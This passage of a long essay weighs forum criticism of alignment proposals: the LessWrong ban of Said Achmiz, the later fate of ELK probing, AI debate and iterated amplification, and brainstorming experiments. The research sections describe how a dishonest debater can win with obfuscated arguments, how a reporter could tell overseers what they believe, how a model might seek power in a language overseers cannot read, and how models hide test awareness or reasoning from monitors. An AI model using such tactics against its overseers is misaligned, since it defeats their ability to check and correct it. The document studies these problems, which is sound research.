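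Zack Davis (2026), a friend of Achmiz, replied in *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”*, which is about 18,000 words long. Davis argues that LessWrong cannot fit one of the two descriptions without also fitting the other, because a forum can force people to get their arguments together only if commenters point out whatever is wrong, including minor errors. Davis also notes that the complaint in the second description is that the criticism is unimportant, unhelpful and condescending, not that it is mistaken.

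Davis gives an example of this kind of critic helping a willing author. Readers had misunderstood the conclusion of a post that Davis had worked on for months. Davis emailed Achmiz one rewrite after another, and Achmiz kept saying that they were confusing. Davis defended a favorite analogy but cut it after Achmiz pointed out where it failed. Davis thinks most people would have stopped objecting to be kind, and that the passage would have been worse as a result. But Davis had asked for this help, received it in private, and had already finished the post once, so the example is weak evidence of how the same persistence affects a stranger who has just posted a sketch.

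Arnold's observation also weakens the claim that rigour requires unpleasantness. If the first comments did most of the good and the long exchanges did most of the harm, a limit on comments per post could keep much of the benefit. The moderators tried such a limit, but Habryka's complaint afterwards was about Achmiz's attacks on authors who used moderation tools, so the trial does not show whether the limit works.

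### Unfinished ideas and minor errors

In 2018, Achmiz responded to Habryka's view that LessWrong should be a safe place to post bad ideas, meaning underdeveloped ones. Achmiz agreed that people should be able to post them, but thought this was useful only with open, civil criticism. An author could defend the idea or thank the critic and drop it, and Achmiz considered neither a punishment. Another participant, who valued the writing of Yudkowsky and Sabien more than unrestricted criticism, replied that such criticism did lead people to post less.

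Users can disagree about which criticisms are acceptable even when a post is labelled as an early idea. One user asked, in a post marked as thinking out loud, why double crux had not become more popular. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning skills, had developed double crux as a technique for resolving disagreements. Achmiz replied that the technique's origin at CFAR counted against it. Habryka later cited this reply as evidence that Achmiz would ignore an author's request not to criticise an undeveloped idea. Davis objects that Achmiz was answering the post's question, and was criticising CFAR and double crux rather than the post.

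One commenter replying to Davis distinguished two kinds of minor objection. The first corrects a real error, such as a sum in a proof that starts at 0 when it should start at 1. The proof survives the correction, but the correction is still useful. The second objects to imprecise wording that everyone understood, such as telling somebody who says "I need to fill my car with gas" that the gas goes in the tank and not in the car. The commenter suspected that Achmiz's opponents were complaining about the second kind while his defenders were protecting the first.

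Davis accepts that some objections are useless but thinks votes can deal with them. Davis also suspects that many authors call an objection trivial because they do not want to hear it. Useless objections are particularly hard to tell from serious ones when an alignment proposal is only a sketch, because a vague phrase may be harmless shorthand or may hide the step that does not work. Even Christiano took years to accept the translation objection to iterated amplification as decisive.

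Vaniver defended the ban by crediting some of the early success of the Royal Society, the scientific academy founded in London in 1660, to its members' careful manners, which kept people attending meetings and supplying data. He acknowledged that his case rested mainly on one historian. Davis had assumed that the experimental method explained the success. Another participant, who had read some of the original sources, thought the manners helped the experiments, because a member could report a different result without accusing anyone of lying, so nobody had to defend his honour. Alignment researchers who argue about systems that do not exist yet cannot disagree this way, because they have no second result to report and can only say that the other person's reasoning fails.

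### The cost of answering

Habryka guesses that adequately answering a critical comment usually takes about five times as long as writing it. A critic who spends an hour asking questions would create about five hours of work for the author. The critic can also leave at any time, while the author usually feels responsible for replying. Habryka compares this to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone disables a website by flooding it with requests. With enough questions, a determined critic could wear down almost any author, whether or not the author's ideas were good.

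Davis agrees that asking questions is usually easier than answering them but thinks this is irrelevant. Checking an idea is often easier than producing one, so any useful system of review will have this imbalance. An honest author gains from a question that exposes a real flaw, and readers can vote down the pointless ones. Thorough answers also tend to earn more karma than questions do, which rewards the author for the extra work.

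These are good reasons to think the work is often worth doing, but the author still has to find the time. The ratio is also likely to be worse for an early idea, because its author may need weeks of research to find the answer. Shah's experience with private messages suggests that the format adds to the work, and that critic and author could reduce it by talking directly.

Authors could save time by not answering comments, but silence may damage their reputations. In 2020 Achmiz wrote that if an author ignores a simple request for a definition or an example, readers should assume the author is ignorant. He explained the same day that somebody else could supply the answer, or the author could do so in later work. In 2023 he told people to ignore comments they did not expect to be productive. Davis argues that silence is evidence of having no answer, whatever the site's rules.

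Silence is weaker evidence that an author has no answer when authors are busy. As an invented example, suppose that 90% of authors who have no answer stay silent. If only 10% of authors who have an answer stay silent, silence multiplies the odds that an author has no answer by nine. If 60% of authors who have an answer stay silent because replying takes too long, silence multiplies those odds by only 1.5. So the more work critics create for authors, the less readers can learn from an unanswered question.

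Votes may mislead authors as well. According to Habryka, readers usually upvote an opening question, and fewer people vote on each reply after that. About three levels down, he said, nearly all the votes come from the moderators and a very small group of highly active users with a strong interest in Achmiz's comments. If the moderators stayed out, this group would vote Achmiz up and the author down, and the author might take that for the opinion of the whole site. Habryka had not looked at the vote data and was not confident this was happening. Achmiz said that some of the comments he considered his best were among his most heavily downvoted. Comment scores are public, so someone could at least check how they change with depth in a large sample of threads.

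### The same complaint on another forum

In 2023 an anonymous user reposted Sabien's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum under a new title about losing creators to a culture of nitpicking. The user had been a member of that forum for more than seven years and had more or less stopped posting on both sites for the reasons Sabien gave. The user estimated, without offering data, that for every well-known person who leaves over this, tens to more than a hundred others leave silently.

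Several commenters recognised the problem. One felt anxious about posting and usually did so only when a subject stirred strong emotions, and suggested that this might help to explain why articles about scandals attracted so many comments. Another had heard from several prominent members of the movement that they hated posting because they were afraid of the replies. A third described expecting a pedantic correction while still typing out rough premises, and giving up on the draft.

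Besides criticism, the anxious commenter mentioned the very high quality of the featured posts as a deterrent. Many came from people with doctorates whose employers paid them to do the research. An amateur's draft looked poor beside these posts, and gentler comments would not change that.

### Checking who left

The strongest claim in Habryka's announcement is that many top authors named Achmiz as one of their main reasons for not posting or commenting on LessWrong. Habryka had earlier guessed that this was how more than half the authors felt if Achmiz had commented on over ten of their posts. He named Yudkowsky, the blogger Scott Alexander, the writer Jacob Falkovich, Elizabeth and himself, and added "dozens of others".

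Davis checked some of the names Habryka had given. Alexander had no direct opinion of Achmiz and remembered no personal experience of him. Habryka recalled discussing Achmiz with Alexander in about 2019, which Alexander did not remember but was willing to believe. Falkovich had written in 2018 that he went from a negative to a positive view of Achmiz once he learned that Achmiz was disagreeable on purpose. Yudkowsky did not respond. Elizabeth had said it would be good if Achmiz left. So of the four people Habryka named besides himself, one clearly agreed with him, two gave accounts that did not fit the claim, and the view of the fourth is unknown.

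Davis concludes that the unnamed dozens cannot count for much. He was campaigning against the ban, and two doubtful names do not show that the rest were wrong, but Habryka had presumably named the people he was surest about. Habryka said he would have made the same decision even if no prominent author had complained, because he had seen enough of Achmiz's comments himself.

Such reports can be unreliable even when nobody is careless, because authors can misremember why they left and moderators are unlikely to know better. In another case, Benjamin Hoffman argued bitterly with Achmiz under an essay in 2018. Habryka later told someone privately that Achmiz had probably played some part in Hoffman's leaving, and the remark reached Davis as a stronger claim. In *Three Missing Cakes, or One Turbulent Critic?*, Hoffman (2025) denied that Achmiz was a major reason and blamed the moderators' behaviour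 and low-value comments. Hoffman at first thought the argument might have been the final trigger, but decided it had not been after Davis pointed out that Hoffman had published 21 posts in the following two years.

Hoffman thought that the quarrel with Achmiz had drawn attention away from a good comment by another reader on the same essay. A persistent critic can therefore do harm by crowding out better criticism, even without driving anybody off the site.

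In *Which top authors did Said Achmiz drive away?* (2025), the user Sting searched Habryka's post and its comments for authors with more than 5,000 karma who had left because of Achmiz. Sting excluded Sabien, because Habryka had said the conflict with Sabien played no substantial part in the ban. Sting found nobody else, though people who had left for good were unlikely to be commenting there. Banning a critic can also put authors off. Several established authors had defended Achmiz, and one of them, Alicorn, who had used the site for sixteen years, said the ban would leave a bad taste on any future visit.

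Some authors write more because they expect a demanding reader. One person who answered Davis had been drafting a long series of posts for years and often imagined Achmiz reading them. This author wanted to publish on LessWrong partly because Achmiz might check whether the argument made sense, but also thought the moderators were right to ban him, because they could not keep putting in the effort of dealing with him.

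In the discussion of *Killing Socrates*, one member of the moderation team proposed counting how many authors had banned a commenter, which is a better measure than anyone's memory. People who quietly leave are very hard to survey, but authors ban commenters for their own benefit, and others can count the bans. Eight users had banned Achmiz from their posts. It is hard to say whether eight is a lot without knowing how many authors he commented on or how many bans other prolific commenters received. A ban also does not mean that the author wanted him gone altogether. The user philh had banned him from some posts and not others, and found him often very annoying but occasionally valuable for saying what few others would.

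Lists of absent authors are even weaker evidence. In *sunwillrise's Shortform*, sunwillrise named several prominent people who seemed to be posting less, including the alignment researcher Richard Ngo, and suspected that Achmiz had contributed a little to the loss of something these authors used to provide. One listed departure turned out to be an April Fools' joke. People also post less because they change jobs, run out of things to say or move to their own blogs.

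Almost none of this testimony identifies an alignment proposal that somebody abandoned or kept private because of harsh comments. The quarrels that people describe in most detail were about yeast, a technique for resolving disagreements, and the forum's rules. These accounts are good evidence that some people find public criticism burdensome and that some avoid it, but the people involved are badly placed to judge how many workable alignment ideas disappear as a result.

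A better test would be to compare how often people posted in the years before and after the ban in August 2025, both for authors Achmiz had frequently criticised and for those he had left alone. If he had been deterring people, posting should have increased more in the first group.

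## What became of proposals that critics had broken

People who drop an idea seldom learn whether it would have worked, but researchers kept working on a few alignment proposals after a critic had described how they would fail. This section covers three of them: training on questions that people can check, AI safety via debate, and iterated amplification. Each has a published proposal, a published counterexample and later work that bears on both.

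This rule leaves out every proposal that nobody returned to, so it misses the false rejections that did the most damage. The cases also overlap, because Christiano helped write all three proposals and all three counterexamples. Someone who breaks his own idea has more reason to try to repair it than a stranger commenting on it does.

To refute a worst-case counterexample, someone would have to show that the failure cannot happen. Good results on current models are not enough, because the counterexamples concern models containing information that no person can check.

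### Training on questions that people can check

ARC broke its first ELK strategy by describing a reporter that answers every training question correctly but only outputs what a person would believe. ARC's researchers then moved on to other strategies. Other people tried versions of the first strategy on real language models using probes. These are small classifiers that take as input a model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer.

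In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues trained a probe without giving it any right answers. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into two statements, one answering it yes and the other no. The probe gives each statement a probability of being true, and training pushes the two probabilities to add up to one and stay away from a half. Exactly one of the statements is true, so they hoped the probe would settle on the model's own representation of truth. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe was on average four percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers, and it stayed accurate when a prompt led the model to answer wrongly. EleutherAI, a research group, built its ELK project on the method. It didn't simply ask a model what it believes because, it argued, language models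 learn to continue human text, and people often write things that are false.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues objected in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023) that many features besides truth behave this way. For example, if a person named in the text has an opinion on the question, exactly one of the two statements agrees with it. They proved that a probe could satisfy the training objective by tracking an arbitrary feature of this kind. When they inserted the opinion of a character called Alice, probes often learned to predict what Alice thought instead of the right answer. These probes were a crude version, in an existing model, of the reporter ARC had imagined that learned what a person believes, although the experimenters had inserted the opinion themselves.

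Mallen, Brumley and colleagues came closer to ARC's strategy in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023). They trained models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name Bob appeared in the text and to answer correctly otherwise. They then trained probes on labelled examples and tested whether the probes could find the right answer while the model was giving the wrong one. The best probe recovered 89% of the gap between the model's performance with and without Bob, as measured by how well a classifier separates true statements from false ones. It recovered 75% on questions harder than those used to train it.

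Honesty mostly carried over from easy questions to harder ones, which someone who had read only ARC's report might not have expected. But the researchers could score the probe only because they knew the answers to the hard questions. Nobody can run the same test on questions beyond all human knowledge, which are the ones ARC was worried about.

### Turning activations into text

ARC wanted a reporter that would answer any question in words, whereas a probe outputs a number for one kind of question. Researchers have since built tools much closer to what ARC wanted. In December 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described Activation Oracles, language models that it trains to answer questions about their own activations.

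In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained two copies of a language model together. One copy turns an activation into a written description, and the other has to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. The reward increases with the accuracy of the reconstruction.

ARC broke a close relative of this idea in its 2022 contest by pointing out that the reporter could hide a code in its wording. The same objection applies to the new tool because, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge, its training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being readable or faithful to the model. The descriptions were readable anyway, and in tests on three Claude models they became more informative during training. One likely reason is that both copies could already write ordinary English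 when this training began. ARC had assumed that a reporter would use whatever code raised its score. In these models, training produced either no such code or one that left plenty of useful content in the text.

Anthropic's researchers used the tool while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. It helped them find cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and they confirmed their findings by other methods. In a separate benchmark, AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with the tool did better than agents without it, and could succeed even when they had no access to the model's training data.

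Anyone who dropped this idea in 2022 because ARC could break it would have given up something auditors now find useful. Of these three cases, it is the closest to a false rejection. But ARC was looking for a complete solution and had said that broken proposals might still help in practice.

Researchers are improving other ways to read activations, including the Jacobian lens, which picks out concepts that a model represents partway through its computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning, though they ask readers to treat the result as preliminary. Much of the gain came from discarding groups of activations that gave poor readings.

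*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain networks completely and towards safety work that should produce results within about 18 months. The team has also put a lot of work into finding out why models misbehaved in particular incidents, which often depends on what was happening inside the model at the time. The team changed its priorities partly because models put less of their thinking into words. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly.

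*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which began as a document for Anthropic's staff in 2025, gives a reason to expect these tools to remain useful. A more capable model can get better at behaving well during a test, but it is not clear that it can get better at doing so without thinking about the test. On this view, reading a model's activations may work for longer than watching its behaviour. ARC's ontology mismatch is a reason for doubt, since a model might come to think in concepts that human language can't describe.

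The same essay held that people could still understand what models of the time were doing by reading their transcripts, and that the problem of overseeing systems smarter than their overseers had not really arisen yet. Researchers have mainly tested probes and text in that easier setting, where they can check the results in some other way, and most of their successes come from it. They have therefore not yet had to face ARC's counterexample, which nobody has refuted. ARC turned away from its first strategy because of the counterexample, while researchers elsewhere continued with similar ideas.

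### Debate and obfuscated arguments

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AIs to argue against each other before a human judge, who would reward the one that gave the most true and useful information. The judge would not need to understand the whole question. If one AI made a false claim, the other could attack it, then keep attacking the weakest part of each defence until the dispute came down to a claim small enough for the judge to check.

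Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, gave grounds for optimism. Under ideal play, a judge with little computing power could settle problems that might take exponentially many steps to solve. But the proof assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power, which nobody expected real AIs to have. The researchers hoped that internal shortcuts would let the AIs come close enough.

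Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, reported in 2020 what happened when people played the game over physics problems. Dishonest debaters found several ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them:

- Some debaters dodged questions, so the new rules made each side state explicit claims and objections.
- Some used an ambiguous phrase and later chose whichever meaning suited them. With AIs, the opponent could question a saved copy of the debater that had not seen the rest of the argument. With people, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part stood in for the copy.
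- Some could keep returning to the same question for ever, so debaters had to spend points to choose where the argument went next.

Then they found a trick they could not prevent. For example, RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but nobody is known to have found its factors. A dishonest debater arguing that it is prime picks a suitable size and makes two claims, that the number has no prime factor below that size and that it has none above. Both debaters know that at least one claim is false, but to say which, the honest one would have to work out something about the factors. If debaters could reliably do that at every step, they could factor the number.

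The trick also works outside factoring. To defend a false conclusion F, a debater can choose any statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, and claim both A and "if A, then F". The first claim is false if A is false, and the second is false if A is true. The debater can defend each claim with a similar pair, and after ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, of which exactly one is false. Nobody knows which one, and a judge who checks a few at random will almost certainly find them all correct.

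Barnes and Christiano could build such "obfuscated arguments" for all the physics questions they were studying. An honest debater may also need a long argument in which every step matters, and a dishonest opponent can then claim that it must contain a mistake without being able to find one. Both cases look much the same to the judge. Barnes and Christiano called the earlier hope "overly optimistic". They concluded that people could trust an argument only if it was short enough to search for mistakes or would still hold if a few of its steps were wrong.

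A reader suggested debating whether the opponent's argument was obfuscated. Barnes thought this was the obvious next step but expected problems. An expert who has spent years solving similar problems may distrust an approach only because it feels messy, and that kind of knowledge is hard to defend to a layperson step by step.

Irving and others had pointed out years before 2020 that the best play might be too hard for real debaters to compute, and work on debate had continued. By 2020, people had used this weakness in experiments, often and in ordinary language. If researchers had dropped debate when someone first raised the objection, they would never have run those experiments and would not have known how serious the problem was.

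### A protocol designed to answer the objection

Researchers responded by redesigning the game. A 2024 protocol avoided obfuscation by making debaters write out their whole argument, which gives up much of the saving that made debate attractive. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, kept the splitting but gave the two AIs different jobs:

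1. The prover answers the question and splits the argument into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives a probability that each subclaim is true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
4. The prover splits that subclaim in turn, and the process repeats until a human can judge what is left.

The prover gains points by correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's error, and more points are at stake in each round. The estimator no longer has to find the flaw. In a simple obfuscated argument with one false subclaim out of ten, the estimator can give each subclaim a one-in-ten chance of being false. The prover does not know where the flaw is either, so it cannot point to a probability that is badly wrong.

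This works as long as the honest prover has a sturdy argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure sturdiness with a number, ρ. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. If a quarter of those favourable studies are wrong, the majority disappears, so an error rate of 1/4 can overturn the conclusion, and ρ is 4. If an argument needs every subclaim to be true, ρ equals the number of subclaims.

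They prove two things about a debate that can go d levels deep. A prover that always answers honestly, with a sturdy enough argument, can expect a score of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on nearly all questions, whatever the estimator does. And against any prover that answers a share c of questions correctly, some estimator can hold the average score to at most

c/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where η is a small amount that the estimator can shrink by using more computing power. Lying therefore costs the prover points. When the conditions hold nearly always and η is small enough, a prover that plays the game well must answer almost all questions correctly.

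The first result holds only if the prover knows the answer to every subclaim and has a sturdy way to split the question. The second requires neither, so a dishonest prover will gain little from an obfuscated argument, even a fragile one. Both assume that the human judgements at the bottom of the debate are right, which they would not be if people shared a systematic bias. The estimator must also be able to draw on the prover's abilities, which rules out a strong AI debating a much weaker one. The guarantee against dishonesty holds only on average over many questions, so the judge may still get a particular debate wrong.

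The proof shows that a good estimator exists but does not give a practical way to train one. The construction corrects the estimator step by step against the true answers, which nobody would have in a real case. The number of subclaims at each level also has to stay small, because the computation the estimator needs grows exponentially with that number.

Training also takes fewer debates when the argument is sturdier. Roughly ρᵈ debates are needed before the rewards carry a useful signal, where d is the number of levels. With ten subclaims at each of five levels, that is about 1,000 debates if ρ is 4. If every subclaim has to be true, ρ is 10 and the number is about 100,000, which is no better than checking claims at random.

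An earlier version of the paper defined the sturdiness of an argument in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Three of the current version's six authors found and corrected the mistake.

### Whether the new protocol answers it

Barnes was impressed by the technical work, but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Barnes thought the protocol did not solve the examples in the 2020 post. Barnes had never doubted that a judge could stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The difficulty was telling obfuscated arguments apart from honest ones that are just as long and fragile, and the new protocol rejects both.

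Brown-Cohen and colleagues agree that the protocol rejects some true conclusions, and say this is unavoidable because it cannot distinguish fragile true arguments from false ones. In effect, the protocol tolerates some false rejections to avoid false acceptances, as harsh critics of a new proposal do. How serious this limitation is depends on how many important questions have sturdy arguments, which nobody knows. Mathematical proofs often depend on every step, and they suggest handling these separately with computer-checked proofs.

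Experiments with language models have given mixed results. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by a team at Google DeepMind, compares debate with training a single model to score well with an AI judge. On mathematics problems, the single model's scores from the judge kept rising, but its real accuracy soon peaked and then fell. Debate training could reduce this problem. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, compares debate with letting one AI advise the judge, using tasks in code, logic and mathematics. Debate helped only when the judge was above a certain level of ability.

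Neither result shows that debaters can overcome obfuscation. A researcher working on debate at the UK AI Security Institute thought that most experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem. The closest test of the new protocol is *When Debate Fails*, in which Guan and Hou trained language models to play it on long reading tasks with checkable answers. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory and still report misaligned incentives.

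Critics have also found faults in debate that would remain even if obfuscation were completely solved. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that debaters can be honest and follow the rules but still reveal information in the transcript that they should not.

The 2020 objection redirected work on debate by giving theorists a definite problem, which they partly solved about five years later. The counterexample still holds for fragile arguments, which the new protocol does not cover, so further work on them is likely.

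### Iterated amplification

Iterated amplification trains each new AI on the answers that a person and copies of the previous AI reach by splitting up hard questions. The hope was that each generation would have an overseer slightly more capable than itself. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano is relatively optimistic about the approach, while MIRI thinks his proposals in this area merely obscure the main difficulties of alignment. In his introduction to a series of posts on the subject, quoted in *Is Iterated Amplification still a current alignment paradigm that's being pursued?*, Christiano called it a plausible algorithm that was "still not really fleshed out".

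The failure story that eventually led Christiano to move on starts from the two ways a model can learn things. It can reason step by step, which the person and the AI copies can follow by splitting up the question. It can also absorb patterns from a huge amount of data, which may not break into steps at all. Suppose a model learns a language just by reading text in it, and then seeks power whenever it works in that language. If none of the overseers knows the language, they may never detect this, however finely they split up the question of what the model is doing.

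Wei Dai raised the problem of translation in 2016, though Dai was not sure that version had much to do with Christiano's later account. In 2020 Christiano described the general problem, which he called inaccessible information, and wrote that his post did not reflect any new pessimism about iterated amplification. A month later he published the idea behind imitative generalization, which tries to give people access to what a model has learned from data. Asked about the timing, he said the post on inaccessible information had mostly clarified hard cases he had described a year and a half earlier.

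No single fatal objection therefore marks the end of iterated amplification. Work on it may have dropped partly for reasons unrelated to its critics, since Christiano had also stopped doing theory for a while to help get applied research started. He said his later return to theory was not because he had decided the algorithms weren't ready.

Obfuscation is a second problem for the method. In a comment on the debate results, Barnes explained that a person might split a question into parts, some of which the AI cannot answer. The final answer could then be wrong, and nobody could tell without unpacking the whole tree of questions. Barnes planned to write a post about this. A later reader could not find the post and asked whether the problem was the main reason interest in iterated amplification seemed to have fallen so much in three years.

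Parts of the idea are still in use. Debate also breaks big questions into small ones, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the two methods among several that try to strengthen human judgement with AI. They hope to combine what they learned about obfuscation with features of the other methods. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* lists ways of amplifying human oversight among the field's needs, and suggests that models may now be capable enough to get such methods started. The failure story also led Christiano to imitative generalization, and from there to ELK.

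Christiano's own criticism redirected his work, but nobody has shown that overseers who split up questions can reach everything a model learns from data. The translation objection is unanswered. It is harder to judge than the objections to ARC's first strategy and to debate, because few people seem to have kept developing the full method after Christiano moved on. Part of the objection could be tested with current models by planting a fault that appears only in a language none of the overseers knows and seeing whether they can find it.

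## Experiments on criticism in brainstorming groups

Psychologists test how criticism affects brainstorming by randomly assigning people to groups with different rules about criticism and counting the ideas each group produces. The problems are simpler than those in AI safety research, but the experiments allow a direct comparison. Nobody can tell from a research proposal's history how it would have fared under different critics.

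### Osborn's rules

Alex Osborn, an American advertising executive, popularised brainstorming, in which a group meets to find as many solutions to a problem as it can. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) summarises his four rules for groups: aim for a large number of ideas, welcome wild ones, combine or improve what others have suggested, and avoid criticism. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Improve Creative Brainstorming With Constructive Criticism* quotes Osborn calling creativity "so delicate a flower" that it thrives on praise but often dies early if people are discouraging. Elizabeth's essay on butterfly ideas expresses a similar worry. Osborn claimed that under his rules the average person could think of twice as many ideas in a group as alone.

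Osborn's rule postponed criticism until people had finished producing ideas. Berkun's *In Defense of Brainstorming* quotes passages from Osborn's book *Applied Imagination* that describe the results of a session as a pool of ideas to screen and evaluate, and that give judgement a larger role than imagination. Experiments on brainstorming mostly cover the first stage, when people are still producing ideas, so they provide little evidence about how strict the later screening should be.

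### Groups compared with people working alone

Taylor, Berry and Block were the first to test Osborn's claim, at Yale in 1958. They asked people to brainstorm for 12 minutes, either alone or in groups of four. They then combined the lists of four people who had worked alone into those of a "nominal group", counting repeated ideas once. Nominal groups produced nearly twice as many different ideas as real groups. In 1987 Diehl and Stroebe listed 22 such comparisons. Nominal groups produced more ideas in 18 of them, and there was no difference in the other four, all of which used groups of two.

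The results for quality were less clear. Nominal groups scored higher in all six studies that added up the quality ratings of a group's ideas, but a longer list tends to have a higher total. There was no consistent pattern across studies that used average quality or counted only the good ideas.

The experimenters in these comparisons normally gave Osborn's rules to everyone, so they did not test the effect of criticism directly. The comparisons show that meeting as a group reduces the number of ideas people produce, even when nobody is supposed to criticise. One possible reason is that people know that others can obey a rule against criticism and still judge them silently.

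### Why groups lose ideas

Diehl and Stroebe tested three explanations in four experiments with students in Tübingen, Germany. People in a group might free ride, making less effort because they expect others to contribute ideas. They might fear how others will judge their ideas. Or they might lose ideas because only one person can speak at a time, which psychologists call production blocking.

The first experiment dealt with free riding. Forty-eight schoolboys spent 15 minutes suggesting ways to improve relations between Germans and foreign guest workers, either alone or in groups of four. The experimenters told half the boys that each person's output would be assessed, and the other half that only the combined output of four people would be. Individual assessment raised the average from about 24 ideas to 32 in real groups, and from 65 to 84 in nominal groups of boys who worked alone. Whether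 the boys worked together or alone had a much larger effect, accounting for 83% of the variance in the number of ideas, compared with 8% for the assessment instructions.

In the second experiment, 36 psychology students worked alone, and the experimenters led some of them to expect an evaluation. One group believed that judges behind a one-way mirror were rating their ideas for quality and originality. Another believed that their teachers would show a video of the session in psychology classes. Across the four topics, students without an audience averaged about 47 ideas per topic, while those with either audience averaged about 26, or 45% fewer. Those with an audience did not report feeling less at ease, and the drop was no larger for topics on which the obvious answers were politically awkward.

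The third experiment combined these conditions, using 64 students working alone or in groups. If fear of evaluation caused the groups' losses, an outside audience should have harmed people working alone more than people in groups, who would already fear one another's judgment. The difference was in that direction but far from statistically significant. With only two groups in each of its eight conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. When students expected individual assessment, the audience lowered the average from 102 ideas to 66 in nominal groups and from about 53 to 40 in real groups. It made little difference when they expected the experimenters to pool their ideas.

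To test production blocking, Diehl and Stroebe put students in separate rooms and asked them how to reduce unemployment in Germany. Each room had a panel of four lights, one for each member of the group. When one person spoke, a light came on in every room, and the others had to wait until it went off.

| Condition | Average number of ideas from four people |
|---|---|
| Ordinary group in one room | 56 |
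| Separate rooms, taking turns, hearing one another | 38 |
| Separate rooms, taking turns, not hearing one another | 46 |
| Separate rooms, told to ignore the lights | 103 |
| Ordinary nominal group | 106 |

Making people wait their turn to speak cut the number of ideas by more than half, even when members could not hear one another and so could not judge one another's suggestions. Whether people had to take turns explained 96% of the variation between conditions. Talk filled only 73% of the session in ordinary groups, so lack of speaking time was not the reason. Diehl and Stroebe suspected that waiting kept people from developing new thoughts, or that members of a group felt less pressure to fill the silence.

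People on a forum can all write at once, so waiting for a turn to speak, the largest cause of lost ideas in these experiments, hardly applies. Fear of evaluation still applies, because posts on LessWrong carry a name or a lasting pseudonym and readers judge them individually. This resembles the experimental condition in which an audience reduced the number of ideas. Fear of evaluation was a minor cause of loss in face-to-face groups, but it could be the main one online.

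The second experiment is also one of the few measurements of deterrence, since the students produced fewer ideas merely because they expected to be judged. But it doesn't show whether the missing ideas were any good. Diehl and Stroebe rated quality only in the first experiment, where people with more ideas also had more good ones (a correlation of 0.82), and then decided that further ratings were not worth the effort. That correlation may not hold for people who expect judges to rate the quality of their ideas. Diehl and Stroebe thought these students produced less because they were holding back ideas they considered poor. If the students judged their own ideas well, they withheld mainly bad ones.

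### Telling groups to criticise

The best-known challenge to Osborn's ban on criticism is *The Liberating Role of Conflict in Group Creativity* (2004), by Nemeth, Personnaz and colleagues. They ran the same experiment at Berkeley, with 52 groups of five women, and in Paris, with 39 groups of five students, most of them women. Each group had 20 minutes to suggest ways to reduce traffic congestion in its own area. One member of each group wrote down the ideas and contributed none.

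The experimenters asked every group for as many good solutions as possible. Some groups got no further instructions. Others heard that research favoured producing many ideas and speaking freely, and that they should not criticise anyone's ideas. A third set heard the same advice about producing many ideas and speaking freely, but were then told that most studies suggest "you SHOULD debate and even criticize each other's ideas". After the discussion, each person privately wrote down any ideas they had held back and any new ones.

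| Average number of ideas | No further instructions | Told not to criticise | Told to debate and criticise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per group, United States | 19.78 | 23.65 | 24.82 |
| Per group, France | 15.50 | 18.29 | 21.00 |
| Later ideas per person, United States | 0.92 | 1.68 | 2.06 |
| Later ideas per person, France | 1.75 | 1.38 | 1.29 |
| Total per person, United States | 5.86 | 7.59 | 8.26 |
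| Total per person, France | 5.70 | 5.96 | 6.45 |

The total gives each person a quarter of the group's ideas plus their own later ones.

Groups told to debate produced significantly more ideas than groups without further instructions, both in the United States (F(1, 33) = 5.23, p < 0.03) and in France (F(1, 26) = 5.76, p < 0.02). In the two countries together, they produced 29% more (p < 0.01). They also produced 9% more than groups told not to criticise, but that difference was not significant in either country or in the combined data. The American students produced more later ideas with either set of instructions than with neither. In France the averages were in the opposite order, but the combined number of later ideas did not differ significantly.

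Nemeth and colleagues gave no effect sizes, but a standard conversion provides rough ones:

d ≈ 2√(F / error degrees of freedom),

where d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread among groups. In the combined data, d is about 0.86 for debate against no further instructions, which is large, and about 0.33 for debate against the ban on criticism. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.33, an experimenter would need nearly 300 groups under those two instructions. Nemeth and colleagues had 62.

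Debate did have one significant advantage over the ban on criticism, in the combined totals per person (p < 0.04). But this test treated members of the same group as independent, although each member's total included the same share of the group's ideas. The comparison between whole groups is safer, because counting 62 groups as 248 people makes a chance difference look more reliable than it is.

So the experiment is good evidence that encouraging criticism did not reduce the number of ideas, although Osborn would have expected it to. It is weak evidence that encouraging criticism works better than forbidding it. No one rated the ideas, so it is unclear whether the debating groups, which had more ideas, also had more good ones.

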